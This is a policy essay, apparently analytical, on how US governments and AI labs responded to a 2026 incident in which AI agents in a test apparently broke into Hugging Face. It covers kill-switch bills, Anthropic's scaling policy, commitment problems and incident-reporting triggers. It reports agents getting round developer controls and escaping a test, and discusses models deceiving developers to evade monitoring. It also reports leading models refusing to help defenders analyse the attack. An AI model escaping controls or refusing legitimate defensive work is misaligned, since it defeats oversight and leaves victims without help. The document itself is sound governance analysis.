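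The marketing theory looks even weaker now that OpenAI has faced a federal inquiry and lawsuits, and says it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. Klonick makes a more careful criticism. She thinks OpenAI flattered itself by describing its own failure as the work of a system too capable to contain, though she doesn't think it staged anything. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims about itself. Klonick fears that it leads legislators to regulate AI as an unstoppable machine when they should be regulating a company that was careless about security.

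Officials disagreed in a similar way. Infobae reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said logs showed the systems had been following instructions and not acting on their own. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. Both men hold the companies accountable without accepting that AI might escape human control.

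That disagreement affects which measures people support. Someone who thinks OpenAI was careless has good reason to want audits, incident reports and liability for damage, but little reason to want slower AI development. People in a calm society could have disagreed in the same way, because records of what the agents did in an attack don't establish how a much more capable system would behave.

The public was more united. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Such polls combine several worries, though, so someone angry about electricity bills might give the same answer as someone afraid of rogue agents.

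### Did the decisions fit the danger?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and whose operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

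Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. One of the two models involved in the July attack was unreleased, and the attack began in a test.

Toner would start by closing the gap the bill leaves. She wants companies to run their pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models they use internally. Later, regulators might work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in large banks. Klonick similarly proposes reporting, independent audits of testing practices, security standards and liability for harm to others.

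The two other federal bills deal with different parts of the problem. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding, monitoring and cutting off AI agents on an organisation's network. The standards might help a hospital under attack, but they wouldn't stop a developer from running a careless test. Mike Lawler, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that "a pause is not a safeguard" and that the United States must not regulate itself into second place.

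The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would expose developers and users to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack something. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains the gap the act would fill. Hacking laws generally require an intent to break in, which a company may lack if it didn't know what its agent was doing. Liability comes after the harm, but the prospect of it gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

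Some people drew nearly the opposite lesson. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model for its defence because the leading American models refused to examine the attack, a task that looked too much like preparing one. Delangue told Fortune that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia had started an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer treats the alliance mainly as lobbying, but the refusals were a real problem for Hugging Face, and a rule that restricts models further could leave the next victim with worse tools.

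Mandatory reporting had the best chance of being adopted. It addresses the danger that caused the shock, an outsider confirmed the attack, and companies give up little by reporting. Lieu and Moran moved so fast that they had probably already drafted part of their bill. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, countries had agreed to report nuclear accidents. By early December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the United States had requested immediate reports but had no new federal law requiring them.

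### Were the decisions carried out?

OpenAI acted first, probably because it didn't need anyone's permission. Its safety framework already committed it to halt development of any model with "critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got round its controls, it paused other work on its most capable models. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). According to press reports, the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

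These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them while its rivals kept working. But it resumed its largest planned training run ten days after announcing the August pause, and had to pause again in September. It also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's delays in November were similar but smaller.

The White House accord at least describes the right problem. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal safety team by the end of the month. They also agreed to announce a process for making sure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, more than six months after OpenAI's disclosure. Trump called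 the accord "morally binding", so a company that misses these dates breaks no law.

Clayton's task force also told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require such disclosure, so the instruction seems to rest mostly on the administration's ability to make life difficult for companies. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees and a risk study, and says that Emil Michael, a Defense Department official, will design the reporting system. In November he was still reporting progress on the standards. NIST and two security agencies published their advice the day after the task force's first meeting.

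The FTC has gone further with powers it already had. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it required Anthropic executives to testify. Infobae reports that the inquiry also includes METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyse their incidents. According to Reuters, the inquiry is the first official American enforcement action over rogue AI agents. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

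Private groups and states have also used existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud law. Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. If a judge agreed, which is very uncertain, Florida would have a binding restraint on development before Congress passed one.

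In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on the two new laws. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires companies to undergo independent testing throughout training and use, but the November recommendations would. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says that the recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

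The federal bills would take even longer. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act on the last day of its term and Trump signed it immediately, the department's rules would be due 90 days later, in early April 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI's disclosure.

### Did turbulence weaken the response?

US officials noticed the attack and largely believed it had happened, but the government adopted no new binding safety rules. Turbulence is one of at least five possible reasons.

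| Explanation | What it would lead us to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delay | Bills move slowly even in quiet times | AI bills were already stuck before July |
| Trump's opposition | Voluntary federal measures, stronger action in some states | Both |
| Lobbying | Popular bills die before a vote | No votes yet, so hard to tell |
| Doubt about the danger | Support for audits and reporting, but not for slowing down | Roughly what officials said |
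| Turbulence | Other crises take officials' time, or turn anger towards other measures | Some of each from November |

Ordinary delay explains much of the lack of a new law. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that the chance of passing an AI safety law before the November election might be remote. Broadband Breakfast notes that a committee had held a bill protecting whistleblowers at AI companies since May 2025 without working through its text. After Sputnik, Congress took most of a year to pass its education law. Four and a half months without a new law is therefore unremarkable, particularly in an election year.

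Trump's opposition would have slowed action in any year. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that at the September hearing, Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly repeated the president's argument about competing with China. The administration could move quickly when it wanted to. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, then lifted them about two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. This suggests that the White House chose a voluntary accord because it preferred one, although officials may have had less capacity by November, after the autumn's crises.

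The election did not remove this obstacle. In the podcast episode *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. An expected veto can also stop a bill earlier, because legislators have less reason to spend months on a bill they expect to fail.

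Lobbying is harder to judge, because lobbyists often succeed by keeping a bill from reaching a vote, and outsiders seldom see that happen. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, had already raised over $100 million to oppose state rules and support friendly candidates. That was eight months before the attack, so the industry didn't need turbulence to become influential. The California laws and the election results show that its spending doesn't always succeed.

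Honest doubt about the danger explains why no government ordered a slowdown, but it does much less to explain the lack of a reporting law, because people who disagree about the danger could have supported the same bill. Klonick, for example, doubts that the attack showed a machine beyond control but still wants mandatory reporting. Clayton has said that the task force is considering it.

There are also signs of turbulence, mostly from November onwards. The chief executive of a chip company admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and Congress turned to investigating him and chip exports. The computer outages took up some of Clayton's time. Around then the White House also fired Sean Cairncross, who had been leading the implementation of the accord alongside Clayton. The reason is unclear and may have had nothing to do with the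 outages.

Yet the work continued. The task force met on 12 November. On 3 December, the accord's signers set their deadlines and Huang testified at a public Senate hearing. The Associated Press reported that the testimony added to the sense of urgency about AI. House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response.

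Turbulence seems to have had a larger effect on which AI problems got attention. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Public anger had made it easier to act on those costs, but the kill switch bill was still in committee.

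Ordinary internal disputes may slow the new Congress as well. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special committee on AI to protect their own powers, according to Lau and colleagues' November roundup. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI, to add audits and more incident reporting, and may lose her Republican partner as a result. Lawmakers still disagree about whether federal rules should override stricter state ones.

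### How much one case can tell us

The comparison with California is the most useful because its officials received the same warning in the same summer. If disruption alone had prevented a federal response, it should have slowed California too. But legislators had introduced both California bills in 2025, a governor doesn't have to worry about China as a president does, and federal officials deal with more crises. The comparison suggests that Trump's opposition was important, but it is only weak evidence that disruption wasn't.

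The absence of a federal law is even weaker evidence, because Washington would usually fail to pass one this soon whether it was calm or turbulent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a calm Washington would fail to pass a binding law within 136 days of such a warning 90 percent of the time, and a turbulent one 97 percent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then saw no law, should raise the probability of turbulence only from 50 to about 52 percent.

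The explanations also overlap. Fear of China makes Trump less willing to restrain developers, and competition over AI is a kind of turbulence. Huang's scandal took up hearings that might have dealt with rogue agents, but it also gave critics of the industry a reason to demand laws. If 2026 had been calmer, there would probably have been neither the scandal nor the same public anger, so it is unclear whether Congress would have moved faster.

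The attack was also a mild test for governments. Nobody had to shut down a system that half the economy depended on, mass layoffs had not begun, and Hugging Face was willing to talk about the attack. A warning that came after years of unemployment, and that the company involved wanted to hide, would strain governments much more.

The new Congress should provide better evidence of what is blocking a reporting law. If both houses pass one and Trump vetoes it, his opposition will be the obvious obstacle. If a bill with enough votes is repeatedly delayed by outages, scandals or layoffs, turbulence will look like a much more likely cause. If the bill stays in committee through a quiet spring, lobbying and the usual slowness of Congress will be more likely explanations.

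## Can the response be settled before the turbulence?

Most of the people who responded to the July attack had to work out what to do after it happened. Governments and developers could make some of these decisions earlier, while they still have the time and the votes. Deciding early can shorten the response time because people will have done part of the work before the warning comes, but it doesn't lengthen the lead time.

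In the invented example, the very turbulent society needed 48 months to respond and had only 36. Suppose turbulence had made each of the calm society's steps four times as long, so that people took 8 months to notice the warning, 16 to believe it, 12 to decide and 12 to act. If a law already specifies the response to a certain test result, people don't have to agree on what the warning means or negotiate what to do about it. Removing the 16 months of coming to believe the warning and the 12 of deciding leaves 20 months, so the response arrives with 16 to spare. Officials who had already drafted the orders and hired the inspectors would need even less time. But people may argue about whether the test result counts, and 16 months of argument would use up the whole margin.

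| Form of early decision | What people settle beforehand | What they still have to do after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment by a developer | The company will stop, or add safeguards, if a test shows a certain ability | Run the test honestly and keep the promise |
| Law with a trigger | A legal duty starts when a model or company passes a threshold | Establish that it has passed |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Who must tell whom, and how soon | Judge whether an event counts |
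| Standing technical body | Staff, expertise and access to models | Interpret a new kind of evidence |
| Emergency power | Which official may order a shutdown | Decide whether to use it |

Katja Grace, founder of AI Impacts, proposed something like the first of these to the whole industry in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She suggested that laboratories agree on precautions for well-defined future situations, from closer vetting to dropping a line of research. Her model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists who had paused some of their own experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

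### A trigger from start to finish

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known if-then commitment in AI. In the version Anthropic adopted in May 2025, one trigger was a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

1. Testing starts when a new model is notably more capable than the last one tested, by default after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements.
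2. Anthropic's staff test a version without safety training, using the tools a realistic attacker would have, and write a report. Ideally, the testing and the decision together take about a month.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report shows that the model is safely below the threshold. If it doesn't, the company acts as though the model has crossed it.
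4. The company applies stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, which it calls ASL-3. If they aren't ready, it can use temporary measures that give the same assurance. Failing that, it withdraws the model or deletes its weights, and it pauses training of any model at least as capable until the security measures are in place.
5. It tells a US government agency that the model needs stronger protection than usual.

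The third step saves the most time, because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025 when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. But the policy required the company only to act "promptly" and set no deadline for finishing the safeguards. Anthropic also ran the test, judged the result and bore the cost itself.

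A footnote also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the threshold, or was about to, without comparable protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

### Why companies break sensible promises

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can have good reason to make a promise and later have good reason to break it, even if it has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believe the announcement, nobody builds there and the government has no houses to protect. But once enough houses stand there, protecting them becomes the better choice, so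 people who expect this will build despite the announcement.

A developer's promise to pause has the same weakness, because the benefits come first. Suppose such a promise is worth 15 to a company, because it attracts staff and reassures regulators. There is a one in five chance that a test will trigger the pause, which would cost 40. The expected cost is 8, so the promise is worth making. But if the test triggers the pause, the company has already had its 15 and faces only the cost. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than 40. People who foresee this won't trust the promise, so the company never gets the 15. The company may therefore benefit from a penalty for breaking it that it can't escape.

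Turbulence makes a promise to pause harder to keep. Pausing means giving up more when rivals are racing, and a public with many other scandals to follow may punish a broken promise less.

Kydland and Prescott suggested making economic rules slow to change, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. Anthropic's policy had no such delay. The board could approve a new version after consulting an outside trust, and the company only had to publish it before it took effect.

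### What Anthropic changed

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On the industry-wide measures, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

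| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay if its safeguards fall short? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| A close competitor with weak safeguards | No |

The promise therefore covers the cases in which a pause has the smallest downside. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. The version that took effect on 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face reported the attack, still had an appendix on competitors.

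Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its tests had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also said that Washington had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

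Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described another problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked those abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This complicates the remedy for time inconsistency. If a company can't escape the penalty for breaking its promise, the easiest way to avoid acting on the promise is to misread the test. It therefore matters more that somebody else does the measuring when the consequences of the result are heavier.

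Karnofsky says the change corrected design flaws, and denies that it came from a sudden realisation that regulation was unlikely. The timing also fits time inconsistency, because the promise was about to become hard to keep. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the required safeguards by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Both explanations are probably right, but better tests alone wouldn't have saved the pledge, since Karnofsky doubts that any leading company will slow down much on its own because of such a policy.

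He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and wouldn't want a joint pause. In the two-player example, such a company thinks disaster is too unlikely to justify pausing, even if it could trust its rival to pause too.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training the next one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly but said they were not a response to a particular danger. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares still jumped on the news. One day's trading is little evidence of how costly a long pause would be, but investors evidently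 don't punish every short one.

This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company with a flexible policy can still be careful. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and a binding commitment is meant to remove that choice. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This if-then promise has no test or deadline, and nobody outside the company decides when the condition has been met.

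### Laws with a start date

Legislators can also go back on commitments they made earlier. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies lobbied for a delay, and the European Commission proposed one in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The EU moved most of the duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

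The EU had decided early but had not finished preparing to carry out its decision. These duties mostly concern unfair or faulty decisions about individuals, so the delay probably matters little for catastrophic risk.

Three US states had adopted laws on the most advanced AI models before the July attack, but only California's was in force. Illinois governor J. B. Pritzker signed the newest, SB 315, on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. The law applies to developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish their safety practices, report serious incidents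 and give employees a protected way to raise concerns. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* says the bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident.

New York's RAISE Act, one of the models for the Illinois law, also requires large developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, but does not require audits. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied in July.

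The Illinois audits will start later, in the second of two waves of duties that Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes. That wave apparently comes in 2028, since Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators moved an effective date back from 2027. Here too, the most demanding duty got the later date. The audits are still worth waiting for, because they address the problem of companies assessing their own work. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes them as a shift from documenting safety processes to showing that those processes work.

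The penalties are small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a violation, which is a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue and almost nothing for one worth over a trillion dollars. A fine that small can enforce a duty that costs little to meet, such as filing a report, but it couldn't enforce a long pause.

### When does a company have to report?

Even California's SB 53, which is already in force, probably didn't oblige OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way, covering four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that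 deceives its developer, but only if the case meets several conditions at once.

| Condition | Did the July attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable, because the agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguably yes, since the test was meant to measure hacking skills |
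| It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Hardest to establish, since the attack injured nobody and did little financial damage |

Investigators usually can't settle such questions without the information a report would contain. Even a company required to report could comply by giving little more than the date and a short summary.

The trigger fails in much the same way as Anthropic's thresholds did, since people have to reach a disputed conclusion about danger before anything happens. A much better trigger is "An AI system got into a computer that its developer had no permission to use", because the victim can often confirm the break-in within days.

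Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures, including in models they use only internally. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice at once and the details after it has contained the problem, and put less urgent findings in periodic reports. They warn that if only a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, companies have a reason to skip the assessment, so the law has to set a minimum standard for testing. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to share what they learn. Some state laws restrict sharing, which could keep a report filed in Illinois from the federal officials who would have to act on it.

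### Rules for the wrong danger

People who write rules early know less about the danger than those who later apply them. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy may have diverted too much effort from many small improvements in general security to protecting model weights from theft. The state laws on incidents concentrate on severe harm and deception, but the first big incident was a test that got out.

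A bad early rule can also last a long time. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. To avoid this, Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise the details as it learns. That would help, but the agency could also loosen a definition when an industry complains. One way to limit this is to let stricter rules take effect at once and apply Kydland and Prescott's delay only to weaker ones, through a notice period.

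Automatic triggers will also go off by mistake. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. About 85 percent of its alarms would then be false. If every alarm shut down a widely used system for months, people would soon demand an end to the rule. A more sensible rule would make each alarm automatically trigger something less disruptive, such as a two-week hold and an outside inspection, with a longer stop only if the inspectors confirm the danger.

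Emergency powers are the riskiest kind of power to grant in advance. An official who can shut down a dangerous system can also threaten a company for political reasons, and excuses would be easy to find in turbulent years. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed the government to rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. The government gave up that power in June but declared another emergency in the autumn, and in 2022 it used the war in Ukraine as grounds for a new one. A law on AI emergencies could reduce the danger by having orders expire after a few weeks unless legislators renew them, letting companies appeal to a court, and requiring an independent technical body to certify that the trigger has been met. Each safeguard would add some delay, but much less than drafting the power after the warning.

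### What has lasted so far

The commitments with the best record are those a company could meet without falling far behind its rivals. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something like the old policy, since the work involved many teams with other priorities. He thinks the target worked because it was ambitious but achievable. Duties to publish have also lasted. After Anthropic published a report on those safeguards, staff who wanted to loosen them often met the objection that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

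Such practices can then become law. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's helped shape the rules in California, New York and the EU, and Karnofsky has found policymakers far more willing to require what companies already do.

Unilateral promises to stop have done worst. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it ever had to pause. OpenAI did pause in August, but only for weeks and on its own terms. The geneticists' restrictions held up better. The US National Institutes of Health backed them by making its safety guidelines a condition of grants in 1976, and it relaxed the guidelines as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared.

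No single funder has that hold over AI developers, so a law would have to take the funder's place. If it stopped every leading American developer at the same threshold, each would lose less by pausing, because none would fall behind the others. They could still fall behind foreign rivals. Congress has not passed such a law, and the duties in New York and Illinois have not been tested under pressure because they don't apply until January.
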